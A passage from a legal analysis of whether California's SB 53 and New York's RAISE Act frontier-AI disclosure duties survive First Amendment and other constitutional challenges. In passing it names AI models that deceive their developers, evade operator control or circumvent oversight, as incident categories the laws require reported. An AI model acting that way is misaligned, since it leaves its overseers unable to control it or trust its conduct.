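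Bernal suggested that the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because xAI's case was too far from the misleading advertisements for which the Supreme Court designed that test. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and thought it was too early to decide whether AB 2013 demanded more than necessary. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, so the ruling is not a secure victory for California. But SB 53's seven items require so little disclosure that it is hard to think of a narrower version that would still give users any information.

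A challenger to SB 53 could use xAI's arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026) describes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising or, alternatively, to speech that proposes a transaction. Sokhansanj thinks either limit would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures. He also notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the issue in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings.

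Even without *Zauderer*, though, California could still win on the basic transparency report under *Central Hudson*, as it did in *Sanchez* on companies' own emissions. The greater risk is a ruling that the report is not commercial speech at all. A non-profit that gave away a frontier model and sold nothing would have the best argument for that, since its report would not relate to any sale. Few such non-profits can afford to train a model on this scale, and a court could exempt one without striking down the duty for everyone else.

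Some of SB 53's smaller duties carry even less First Amendment risk. Employers already have to tell workers about many of their legal rights, and the notice to employees who assess catastrophic risk is another notice of this kind. The duty to explain redactions concerns the developer's own document, and the developer can avoid it by not redacting anything.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not compel disclosure, so it falls outside the order's second category. It could still face a First Amendment challenge as a restriction on speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, so a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. California could more easily penalize a false claim made to customers than an executive's remark in a public debate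 about AI policy.

### The framework as a statement of company policy

The best authority for the framework comes from *X Corp.*, a case that California lost. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the panel suggested a state could require platforms to publish their terms of service and "existing content moderating policies". AB 587 went further by making companies address hate speech, racism and other politically charged topics that the state had named.

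A defender of SB 53 can say that a framework is a policy of the kind the panel described. It describes how a company protects its model weights, who is responsible for safety decisions, and what happens after an incident. An outsider with access to the company could check whether those statements are true. None of the ten topics concerns whether advanced AI is dangerous overall or whether the state is right to worry about it.

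The critic first disputes the word "existing", because SB 53 makes a large developer write a framework even if it has never had one. A company without a policy on models that circumvent oversight must still put something under that heading. It could truthfully write that it has no policy, but the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a similar defense of AB 587, that a platform could report having no definition of racism.

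The critic can also object to the headings, most of which depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, borrows a division of the AI debate into three camps: accelerationists, who consider rapid development essential to economic and geopolitical leadership; safetyists, who fear an existential threat; and sceptics, who think such fears distract from present harms such as bias and fraud. On that account, SB 53 makes companies from all three camps organize a public document around the safetyists' main concern. Tran presents the law as a compromise among the camps, which is a fair description of the politics but does not answer the objection.

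The comparison with AB 2013 also stops being helpful here. xAI argued that the training-data law was really about bias. Bernal rejected the argument because the evidence was a supporter's testimony, quoted in a legislative analysis, and the law itself required no disclosures about bias. A challenger to SB 53 would not need to rely on legislative history, because catastrophic risk is in the text.

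SB 53's framework requirement seems similar to part of SB 261, the climate disclosure law at issue in *Sanchez*, which required companies to report the measures they had adopted to reduce and adapt to climate risk. California told the Ninth Circuit that SB 261 asked companies what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought about climate policy. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, a report on the oral argument, gives the state's example of a company disclosing that the war in Ukraine threatens its supplies without commenting on the war. The panel nevertheless found the whole law likely unconstitutional.

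A law that requires a company to describe its own conduct may therefore still violate the First Amendment. But SB 261 required companies to report those measures as responses to risks they had to predict in the same report, so the court had little reason to judge the measures separately from the predictions. In contrast, a developer can describe how it secures its model weights without predicting any risks.

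The framework probably divides along that line. Topics such as security, governance and incident response concern the company's own operations and matter to business customers who will depend on the model and to investors who would lose money if someone stole it. A court that followed *Sanchez* on Scope 1 and 2 emissions would probably treat those parts as commercial speech and uphold them under *Central Hudson*. The topic on thresholds is more open to challenge because a developer has to say what it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But the developer is still reporting a rule it chose, and SB 53 does not make it defend the rule.

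The duty to justify a material change does require a company to defend its decision. In *X Corp.*, one of the alternatives the court preferred would have let platforms release examples of removed posts without explaining why they removed them. Sokhansanj and Arnold, however, list an unexpected use of *Zauderer*, applied to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that made companies give their reasons for buying back their own shares. A statement of reasons can therefore count as factual. But a share buyback is a financial transaction, and a company's reasons for relaxing a biological-weapons threshold are less closely connected to one.

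### Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

Both sides have a serious case on the risk summaries that large developers must add to their transparency reports.

The critic starts with the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must judge whether its model could foreseeably contribute to a disaster on the scale the statute sets. Such a disaster may never have happened, so there may be no accident record to consult. Experts disagree about how likely one is, and the White House dismissed the concern as speculation in its draft order. California chose the subject, the thresholds and the kinds of incident, and the developer must publish its opinion in those terms.

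Two cases also support the critic's argument. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports in which businesses assessed whether their services might expose children to harmful content. In *Sanchez*, according to Stempel, the panel unanimously agreed that SB 261 forced companies to share "value-laden" judgements on a "politically fraught" subject. Judge Nguyen, an Obama appointee, wrote that part and was joined by judges appointed by George W. Bush and Donald Trump, so the SB 261 ruling should not be dismissed as one faction's view.

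Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful, or that undercut a company's own message, than of disclosures that simply explain how a product works. They say this is not a formal rule. The pattern also helps the critic, because a published finding that a model brings its users closer to making a nerve agent plainly implies that the model is harmful.

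The defender would describe the same document as a summary of product tests. The developer builds the model, decides how to test it and reports the results, such as how often the model completed a simulated cyberattack. SB 53 supplies no warning text and sets no passing score, so a developer that found nothing alarming can say so. The law addresses deaths and destroyed property, whereas the children's code was defective because it addressed exposure to speech that the state dislikes.

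California also has to connect the summaries to a transaction. A hospital or bank that plans to connect a model to its own systems has an obvious interest in whether the model evades its operator's control. Someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails has much less use for a test of biological knowledge, because other people's misuse of the model is no more likely to hurt subscribers than anyone else. For that kind of risk, California's better argument is probably that the summaries inform investors. *Sanchez* accepted that emissions data could warn investors of weaker returns, even though greenhouse gases mostly harm people who have no dealings with the company. Similarly, a developer whose model helped cause a disaster would face enormous claims. California would need evidence that investors use this information, since the same court rejected Scope 3 reports partly because their connection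 to investment decisions was too weak.

The table takes the distinctions that a defender might draw between SB 53 and SB 261 and assesses each after *Sanchez*.

| Proposed distinction | Does it hold after *Sanchez*? |
|---|---|
| The summaries concern the company's own product | Mostly. Test results describe the model itself. But many catastrophic risks depend on what users do, and the court treated third-party conduct as a reason to find Scope 3 reports non-commercial. |
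| They report measurements and not predictions | For tests already run, yes. A conclusion that a catastrophe is or isn't foreseeable is still a prediction. |
| The company chooses its own method | Partly. SB 261 told companies to follow the recommendations of an international task force, while SB 53 leaves testing to the developer. The state still defines the risk. |
| The company need not express an opinion on policy | Partly. Morrison Foerster say the court objected to SB 261's "normative assessments" of how climate change should influence business models and strategic planning. SB 53 asks for nothing as broad, but a decision that some remaining risk is acceptable involves values. |
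| The company can report that it found no serious risk | No. California made the same point about SB 261 and lost. |
| Catastrophic AI risk is a technical subject, not a political one | Weakly. Much of the testing is technical, but the risk is now a subject of national political argument. |

The first two distinctions are the strongest, but they protect only part of the summary. A court could reasonably treat test results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the steps taken as facts about a product, and apply *Central Hudson* to them. If the court read the statute to require a developer's opinion on how likely a catastrophe is, it would have good reason to apply strict scrutiny to that part.

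Much may therefore depend on how California interprets SB 53. "Summaries" and "results" could mean only what the developer tested, what it measured and whether the model crossed a threshold in the framework. If the state attorney general adopted that reading, the duty would more closely resemble emissions reporting. If the attorney general instead penalized a developer for an unpersuasive discussion of risk, SB 53 would more closely resemble SB 261.

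Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but under strict scrutiny the state would probably struggle to show that SB 53 is narrowly tailored. The *Sanchez* panel suggested voluntary disclosure and direct regulation as alternatives. Direct regulation here would resemble SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it, and Tran describes SB 53 as the product of that failure. California chose disclosure because it was milder for developers, but a court applying strict scrutiny could consider direct regulation less restrictive because it would compel less speech.

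The state has a stronger argument against the other alternatives than it had for climate, because it can estimate a factory's emissions from public data but cannot test a model it has no access to. The legislature had also already found that voluntary reporting produced inconsistent results. It is uncertain whether this would be enough, since few laws survive this test.

### Reports that only officials see

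SB 53's incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, and neither reaches customers or investors.

The leading Supreme Court case on confidential filings is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general the federal tax form listing their major donors' names and addresses. The state promised to keep the forms confidential, but it had accidentally put almost 2,000 of them on a public website. The foundation argued that donors would stop giving if they feared exposure.

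The Court struck down the requirement for all charities by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts applied **exacting scrutiny**, under which a disclosure requirement must be substantially related to a sufficiently important state interest and narrowly tailored to it. This test is easier to meet than strict scrutiny because the state does not have to use the least restrictive means. Only two other justices fully joined Roberts on the choice of test. Two more thought the law failed either way, and Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny. California's requirement failed because it was not narrowly tailored. The state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities every year but almost never used them to begin an investigation, and it had not seriously considered asking for a list only when it suspected fraud.

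In 2026 the Court returned to the subject in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, in which New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a faith-based non-profit for information about its donors. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) reports that on 29 April all nine justices held that the group could challenge the subpoena in federal court. According to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the subpoena had already injured the group because it would deter donors, even though no court had yet enforced it. The ruling concerned standing, the right to bring a case, and left open whether the subpoena was lawful. In *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026), the winner of the 2021 case notes that it had urged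 the Court to decide *First Choice* under that case's precedent.

Both cases protect freedom of association, the right to join and support a group without fear of exposure. An incident report on stolen model weights does not identify anyone's political supporters, so the cases do not apply directly to an AI company. They still establish that a demand for information can burden First Amendment rights even if the public never sees the answer.

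The Ninth Circuit has applied that principle beyond donor lists. In *NetChoice*, it cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation* and applied strict scrutiny to children's-risk assessments even though they were confidential. That ruling is the main obstacle to arguing that confidentiality alone protects SB 53's filings from a First Amendment challenge.

Other federal appeals courts have been more willing to let the government compel disclosures to itself. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's compelled-speech defence for refusing to name, on a tax form, clients who had paid in cash. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the District of Columbia Circuit rejected a fund manager's objection to giving information to the SEC, noting that the agency was the only audience. Neither decision binds a court in California, but governments would struggle to collect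 taxes or inspect factories if every form had to survive strict scrutiny.

The Ninth Circuit sided with Oregon in August 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), reversing a decision in favour of drug makers who had brought First Amendment and takings claims against the state's drug-price transparency law. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, and the manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The ruling shows that companies do not win every challenge to mandatory reporting in this circuit, though drug prices are much closer to a commercial transaction than an account of an AI system deceiving its developer is.

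Confidentiality helps California because a company that writes only to an emergency agency does not have to repeat the state's message to its customers or damage its own reputation, and officials need prompt information to respond to an incident. But a confidential report cannot help anyone choose a product, so the state loses its easiest route to *Central Hudson*, which depends on a connection to a sale or investment. If a court insisted on asking whether the report was commercial speech, a confidential report could face a harder test than a public one. The sensible approach is for courts to ask that question about statements to the market and to judge filings with a regulator by whether the regulator needs them. The Ninth Circuit has not clearly adopted that approach.

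Incident reports should be the safer of the two, because an actual event triggers them and they consist mostly of facts about it. The weak point in SB 53 is the deception category, where the developer must decide whether a model's behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the developer is still mainly reporting something its model did, and federal law has long imposed a reporting duty that also requires some judgement: manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. SB 53's duty would probably survive exacting scrutiny and has a reasonable chance under strict scrutiny, because the state cannot respond to an incident it does not know about.

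Internal-use summaries are more vulnerable to challenge. Companies send them every three months by default, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and they contain judgements about risk. A critic would compare them with the donor lists, and the comparison would be strong if the Office of Emergency Services files them unread. California can reply that only a few large companies send them, and that the state could not wait for a reason to request them because nobody outside a company can see how it uses an unreleased model.

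SB 53's duty covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A defender can read this as requiring the developer only to pass on what it has already concluded, not to form a new opinion. The code in *NetChoice*, by contrast, required businesses to produce the assessments. The *NetChoice* court's tentative remark about laws on measuring and reporting risks also helps California a little.

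### A sample framework, marked up

A framework usually mixes facts, policies and judgements. The table classifies seven invented statements that a large developer might include in one. The statute's topics would prompt the first six. Entries such as "Likely valid" assume a judge who follows *Sanchez*.

| Statement in the framework | Kind | Test a court would probably apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
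| "Two employees must approve any copy of an unreleased model's weights." | Fact about current practice | *Central Hudson*, or *Zauderer* if the court allows it | Likely valid |
| "An outside laboratory tested our last two models for cyberattack skills." | Fact | *Central Hudson*, or *Zauderer* if the court allows it | Likely valid |
| "Our safety committee reviews every model before wide internal use." | Own policy | *Central Hudson* | Likely valid |
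| "We treat a model as high-risk if it helps a novice plan a biological attack in more than 5 per cent of trials." | Own policy that contains a judgement | *Central Hudson* if the court sees an operating rule; strict scrutiny if it sees an opinion on acceptable risk | Probably valid, but open to argument |
| "We raised that figure from 3 per cent because the old limit flagged harmless models." | Reasons for a policy | Uncertain | Could go either way |
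| "With our safeguards, a catastrophe caused by our models is not reasonably foreseeable." | Judgement about risk | Strict scrutiny | At serious risk, if the law really requires it |
| "Governments should slow the development of AI." | Political opinion | None, because SB 53 does not compel it | No compelled-speech claim |

The last row is a reminder to remove the volunteered material first. Companies also use these documents to explain their values and argue for policies, so a reviewer who treated every opinion in a published framework as compelled would badly overstate SB 53's reach. The reviewer has to trace each statement to a topic in the statute.

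The same caution applies to the sixth row. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches its assessments and mitigations, and a framework could do that without saying that the company's models are safe. If the developer added that statement for its own benefit, the state did not compel it. The statement would raise the stronger constitutional objection only if California treated a framework without it as incomplete.

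Row four shows why the label "policy" does not settle the matter. An engineer can check the 5 per cent figure against test records, and the company uses it to make decisions. But measurement cannot determine whether the limit should be 5 per cent or 1 per cent. The *Sanchez* majority approved of disclosures that did not require a company to assign moral significance to its emissions. Publishing a threshold comes closer to assigning moral significance than publishing an emissions total does, although the reader learns only where the company set its limit.

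### Voluntary publication and support for the law

Tran writes that SB 53 formalizes what a few developers, such as Anthropic, were already doing, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill openly. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the trade group Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. The objections Tran reports were about duplicate reporting and slower innovation, not free speech. Sokhansanj notes that after AB 2013 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic posted the training-data summaries it requires, while xAI was fighting that requirement in court.

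Neither Anthropic's support for SB 53 nor companies' voluntary publication waives anyone's First Amendment rights. Anthropic's support cannot bind xAI, and Anthropic itself could later object to a particular demand. A company that publishes something voluntarily this year keeps the right to say less next year, and SB 53 removes that choice. Social media companies had published moderation policies before AB 587, and the Ninth Circuit still found that law's reporting demands likely unconstitutional.

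Voluntary publication is more useful as evidence. In *X Corp.*, the court doubted that platforms had an economic reason to write the required reports. If AI developers release safety documents alongside new products without being legally required to, and sales staff show them to business customers, California can argue that these documents serve a commercial purpose. Publishing before the law required it also suggests that the burden is modest, at least for those companies.

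The same evidence can help a challenger. Under strict scrutiny, the state must explain why it needs to compel disclosure when companies already publish voluntarily. According to Stempel, the *Sanchez* panel suggested that California could have circulated existing disclosures. A challenger could similarly propose a state website that collects the frameworks developers choose to publish. California would answer that some companies did not publish. Tran mentions criticism of xAI for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reports, and a collection of voluntary documents would leave out the developers whose practices the public knows least about.

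Industry practice also matters when a company asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications. The company usually has to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). California could point to developers for whom SB 53 changes little. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit found that the assessment duty raised the same First Amendment problem for every covered business, so differences between companies did not save it. If a court saw SB 53's risk summaries the same way, it would not matter how many developers had already published their own. A challenger would have a harder time showing that the whole framework duty is invalid, because each company writes different policies and many of them are plainly operational.

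## Applying the First Amendment tests to the RAISE Act

New York has a better chance of defending the RAISE Act's safety framework than California has of defending SB 53's, even though much of the wording is the same. A developer challenging the RAISE Act would normally sue the state attorney general in federal court in New York. Appeals from there go to the Second Circuit, which has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test more widely than recent Ninth Circuit panels. New York's advantage is smaller where a developer must give its opinion about a risk, because the Second Circuit has endorsed part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on compelled opinions.

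No court appears to have ruled on the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these conclusions are predictions too.

### Mercury labels and calorie counts

In *Volokh v. James* (2025), a dispute over a social media law, the Second Circuit reviewed its precedents on compelled disclosure, two of which are especially useful to New York.

*National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001) concerned a Vermont law that required light bulbs containing mercury to carry labels disclosing the mercury and telling people to dispose of the bulbs as hazardous waste. The court upheld the requirement under *Zauderer*, reasoning that accurate commercial disclosure "does not offend the core First Amendment values". Vermont wanted to keep mercury out of the environment, which protects people who never buy a bulb, rather than to correct deceptive advertising. Judge Bernal, by contrast,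 declined to apply *Zauderer* to California's training-data law because the case was too far from misleading advertising.

In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), chain restaurants objected to posting calorie counts on their menus. The numbers were factual, but the restaurants did not want to tell customers that calories mattered more than other nutrients. The court upheld the rule because the city's focus on calories was rational and the restaurants could add other nutritional information. A speaker's disagreement about a fact's importance therefore did not make the fact controversial.

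Both cases are older than *NIFLA*, but the Second Circuit still follows them. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), it applied *Zauderer* to a notice in employee handbooks about a ban on discrimination over reproductive health decisions. That subject is close to the one in *NIFLA*, but the court reasoned that the law's existence and contents were not controversial, even if the policy behind it might be.

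The Second Circuit has also ruled against disclosure laws. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), a case about labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, it held that consumer curiosity alone did not justify a compelled statement. In *Evergreen v. City of New York* (2014), it refused to apply *Zauderer* to a rule requiring pregnancy centres to disclose whether they provided abortions or referrals, and the rule failed intermediate scrutiny. New York should therefore defend the RAISE Act as a safety measure, not only as a way to satisfy public curiosity about AI.

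### The notice about algorithmic pricing

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires retailers to tell customers when they use personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation sued, and in October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case because the group had not plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation, as Stempel reported.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes Rakoff's reasoning that the notice is "necessarily accurate" because a retailer has to give it only when it has used personal data to set the price. The NRF relied on Ninth Circuit cases in which a literally true warning was still misleading. Rakoff wrote that the Second Circuit had no similar precedent and that, in any case, the NRF had not plausibly alleged that this notice was misleading. The objection that a required disclosure is misleading would be weaker against the RAISE Act, because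 the act lets a developer choose its own words.

On appeal, the NRF (2026) argued that Rakoff was wrong to apply *Zauderer* and that it was too early to choose a test. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) summarizes a brief supporting the NRF, which called the notice "large and ominous" and said that New York had shown no public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state. The Second Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal as of early December 2026.

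### *Volokh v. James*

New York passed its Hateful Conduct Law after a gunman attacked Black shoppers in Buffalo in 2022. It requires social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct", defined as using a network to vilify, humiliate or incite violence against a group because of race, religion or another listed characteristic. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs The Volokh Conspiracy, and other plaintiffs challenged the law, and a trial judge blocked it.

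The Second Circuit found that whether *Zauderer* applied depended on what the law required. If a network only had to publish its moderation policy, whatever it said, *Zauderer* applied and the law would survive, because the fact that a company had adopted a policy was uncontroversial even if the policy itself was controversial. If the policy had to address the state's definition of hateful conduct, *Zauderer* would not apply and the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because New York would be making each network build its policy around the state's categories. The court drew on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* for this second conclusion.

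The Second Circuit thought the unconstitutional reading was the more natural one, but it asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, to interpret the statute. In June 2026 the state court chose the reading that would save the law. The majority said it was applying "ordinary canons of statutory construction", as quoted in Freeman (2026), *Plaintiff Social Media Platforms Brought Suit in Federal Court Claiming Certain Provisions*. According to Mann and Polster (2026), *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct*, the vote was four to three, and a network can now comply by announcing that it never removes anything. The dissenters objected that the majority had in effect interpreted the Hateful Conduct Law as if it did not refer to hateful conduct.

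The case is back at the Second Circuit, which has ordered more briefing and does not appear to have ruled. Mann and Polster expect the court to let the law take effect.

### *X Corp. v. James*

The clearest conflict with the Ninth Circuit comes from a trial court ruling on New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires large social media companies to file reports on how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The act closely resembles AB 587, the California law that X had already challenged successfully in the Ninth Circuit.

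Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge on 26 August 2026, writing that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" to the law, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). In his view, New York was only asking companies to speak truthfully about their services. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026) also quotes him as saying that speech does not stop being commercial just because it "alludes to a matter of public debate".

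If other judges adopted that reasoning, most of the RAISE Act's public disclosures would survive a First Amendment challenge. But Cronan's decision does not bind them, and it is hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's view in *Volokh* that a state may not make companies write policies around its definition of hateful conduct. The Second Circuit does not appear to have reviewed Cronan's decision.

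### The published framework

The RAISE Act's framework requirement falls between the two readings in *Volokh*. A developer cannot comply by posting just any safety policy, because § 1421 lists ten topics and ties most of them to the state's definition of catastrophic risk. A court therefore could not save the requirement with the kind of interpretation that saved the Hateful Conduct Law. A challenger would argue that New York is again making companies organize their policies around the state's categories.

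New York can answer that the categories in *Volokh* covered lawful speech. A social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to carry, so a policy built on the state's definition would have burdened that expression. A company does not express anything by deciding who may copy a model's weights. On topics like access to weights, a developer who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated is in much the same position as a restaurant that must post calorie counts it considers unimportant. The state has chosen the subject, but the developer can publish its disagreement alongside the required facts.

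This answer should succeed for security, governance and incident response. It is weaker for mitigations that limit what a model will say, because a policy on which questions a chatbot refuses is closer to a content moderation policy. Even for those mitigations, New York does not tell developers which answers to restrict.

The RAISE Act's wording differs slightly from SB 53's, with mixed effects. A New York framework must describe how the developer "handles" each topic, which points to actual practice and so to facts. But the description must be "in detail", and that would make it hard for the state to repeat its concession in *Volokh* that a network could comply with a policy of responding to complaints at its own discretion. A one-line entry of that kind would not be detailed enough.

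New York also can't defend the RAISE Act with one of the arguments the *Volokh* majority used. The dissenting judge feared that the attorney general would penalize networks for departing from their own published policies, and the majority replied that the Hateful Conduct Law did not create that kind of liability. The RAISE Act does, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. This matters little for most of the ten topics, because a state can usually regulate how a company secures its systems without restricting speech, but it would matter if a company departed from its published policy on a model's answers.

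### Summaries of risk assessments

*Sorrell* gives New York a stronger argument than California has that its required disclosures are commercial. California must connect its risk summaries to a sale or investment, which is difficult when the main danger is that someone else will misuse the model. In *Sorrell*, the Second Circuit treated Vermont's mercury label as a commercial disclosure even though the label protected the wider public. New York can likewise describe a safety test result as a fact about a hazard in the company's product.

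The comparison is limited because checking whether a bulb contained mercury took no judgement, whereas developers disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities and what the results mean. In *Volokh*, the Second Circuit quoted the Ninth Circuit's distinction between a company's policies and its "opinions about and reasons for those policies". A required statement on whether a catastrophe is foreseeable would therefore be vulnerable in New York too, as would the duty to justify a material change to the framework.

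*Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit's climate decision, does not bind New York courts, but a judge there could still find its reasoning against compelled predictions persuasive, so New York would be wise to read § 1421 as requiring methods and results rather than predictions.

### The 72-hour deadline

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline increases the burden and the chance of error, though it makes the report no less factual. Three days after a theft of model weights, a company may not know whether anyone has been hurt, which can determine whether the theft must be reported. Because the 72 hours start once the company has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, a challenger could argue that New York compels speculation.

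That argument is fairly weak because the required contents are brief. A developer can state what it does not yet know, and the act's exemption for reasonable good-faith statements should protect a report that later proves wrong. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already requires banks and insurers to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. A court would probably hesitate to adopt a First Amendment theory that also threatened those rules.

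It is less clear which test the court would use. *Zauderer* developed around information that businesses must give their customers, while incident reports go only to officials. In 2018 the Second Circuit applied exacting scrutiny when it upheld New York's demand for charities' donor lists, but the Supreme Court undercut that ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation* in 2021. The circuit's precedents therefore help New York less here than they do for public documents, though the Ninth Circuit's decision on confidential assessments in *NetChoice* would not bind the court.

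A 2026 decision also suggests that a demand for data can violate the First Amendment even if the public never sees the data. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that the Second Circuit found that a city law violated the First Amendment by requiring delivery apps to share customer data with restaurants. An incident report gives a regulator information about the developer's own model, rather than giving other private businesses information about customers, so the state has a much stronger reason to require it.

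### The ownership statement

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in New York (§ 1428). Developers must list their contact details and owners but don't have to express an opinion about AI, so the statement is one of the act's safer disclosures under the First Amendment.

An investor could compare the list of owners to the donor lists in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*. The comparison is weak for an ordinary shareholder, who has bought part of a business rather than joined a cause. The requirement to name people who held 5 per cent of a private company at any time in the previous five years is harder to justify, because a former owner may have no influence over current models. The threshold for listed companies is much higher, at 50 per cent, possibly because federal securities rules already require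 most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves publicly.

A challenger might do better to attack the link between the statement and the right to operate. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni held in *RealPage v. James* that a program's rent recommendations were commercial speech. She blocked a New York provision restricting landlords' use of such recommendations, though she called the decision a "close call". If a frontier model's outputs are also speech, the developer could argue that § 1428 requires a licence to speak.

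Courts accept some permit systems, and in *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941) the Supreme Court allowed a fee that covered the cost of administering and policing parades. The filing and payment conditions in § 1428 do not depend on what a model says. The argument would become serious if officials used the filing process to keep out a developer because they disliked its model. Even then, the problem would be the restriction on operating the model, which falls outside the order's second category because that category covers only compelled disclosure or reporting.

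### One federal list and two sets of precedents

The order's test is whether a disclosure "would violate" the Constitution, but the order does not specify which court's precedents Commerce should apply. Commerce could therefore list SB 53 and the RAISE Act together with a single explanation, although the likely results for the two laws differ.

| Duty | SB 53 in the Ninth Circuit | RAISE Act in the Second Circuit |
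|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a released model | Likely valid under *Central Hudson* | Likely valid under *Zauderer* |
| Operational parts of the framework | Likely valid under *Central Hudson* | Likely valid, probably under *Zauderer* |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Results of risk tests | Probably valid, but exposed to *Sanchez* | Probably valid, with help from *Sorrell* |
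| Opinions on whether a catastrophe is foreseeable, if required | At serious risk | At serious risk, though *Sanchez* is not binding |
| Incident reports | Probably valid; test unsettled | Probably valid despite the shorter deadline; test unsettled |
| Ownership statement | No such duty | Likely valid |

The test matters even for duties predicted to be valid in both columns. California needs evidence under *Central Hudson* that a disclosure directly advances a substantial interest. New York has less to prove under *Zauderer*, and the dismissals in the NRF and X cases show that a state can sometimes win before either side presents evidence.

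A reviewer of a federal classification of the RAISE Act should therefore check which cases it cites. An explanation based on *Sanchez* or *X Corp. v. Bonta* may describe California's position fairly while omitting the decisions that a New York judge must follow. The First Amendment is the same in both states, so the Secretary of Commerce could believe that the Second Circuit is wrong, but should then acknowledge in the evaluation that this view conflicts with controlling law. The reverse mistake is to cite *Sorrell* as if it protected SB 53.

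### A possible Supreme Court case

A conflict between federal appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case. Sokhansanj and Arnold say courts disagree on whether *Zauderer* is a general test for compelled commercial speech, an exception to *Central Hudson*, or a rule limited to preventing deception. The conflict over social media reports is less developed, because *X Corp. v. James* is only a trial court decision and the Second Circuit cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* with approval in *Volokh*.

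If the Second Circuit upheld the Stop Hiding Hate Act, it and the Ninth Circuit would have reached opposite results on very similar laws. The Supreme Court might find the Second Circuit case easier to review than most of the Ninth Circuit's, because Cronan dismissed the suit, while many of the California rulings concerned preliminary injunctions. The Court could still decline to hear it, and a ruling on hate speech reports would not necessarily set a rule for AI safety documents.

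A ruling that limited *Zauderer* to preventing deception would probably hurt New York more than California. The mercury and calorie decisions would lose much of their authority, and New York would have to defend its disclosure requirements under *Central Hudson*, as California already does. A ruling that adopted the Second Circuit's approach would help California most on factual disclosures and least on opinions about catastrophic risk.

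Until the Supreme Court resolves the issue, a developer could win in California and still have to publish nearly the same framework under New York law. It could leave the framework off a page aimed at Californians, but they could still read the version published for New York.

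## Objections under other parts of the Constitution

The compelled-disclosure category also covers disclosures that would violate "any other provision of the Constitution". A federal lawyer would most likely argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act burden interstate commerce, take trade secrets without payment, or are too vague. All three objections are weaker than the First Amendment objection to the risk summaries the acts require. The strongest is a vagueness argument against one kind of incident report.

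### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed no law. Section 3 of the order lists violating this limit as a ground for suits by the AI Litigation Task Force, as did the November draft quoted in National Law Review's *When Federal Preemption Meets AI Regulation* (2025).

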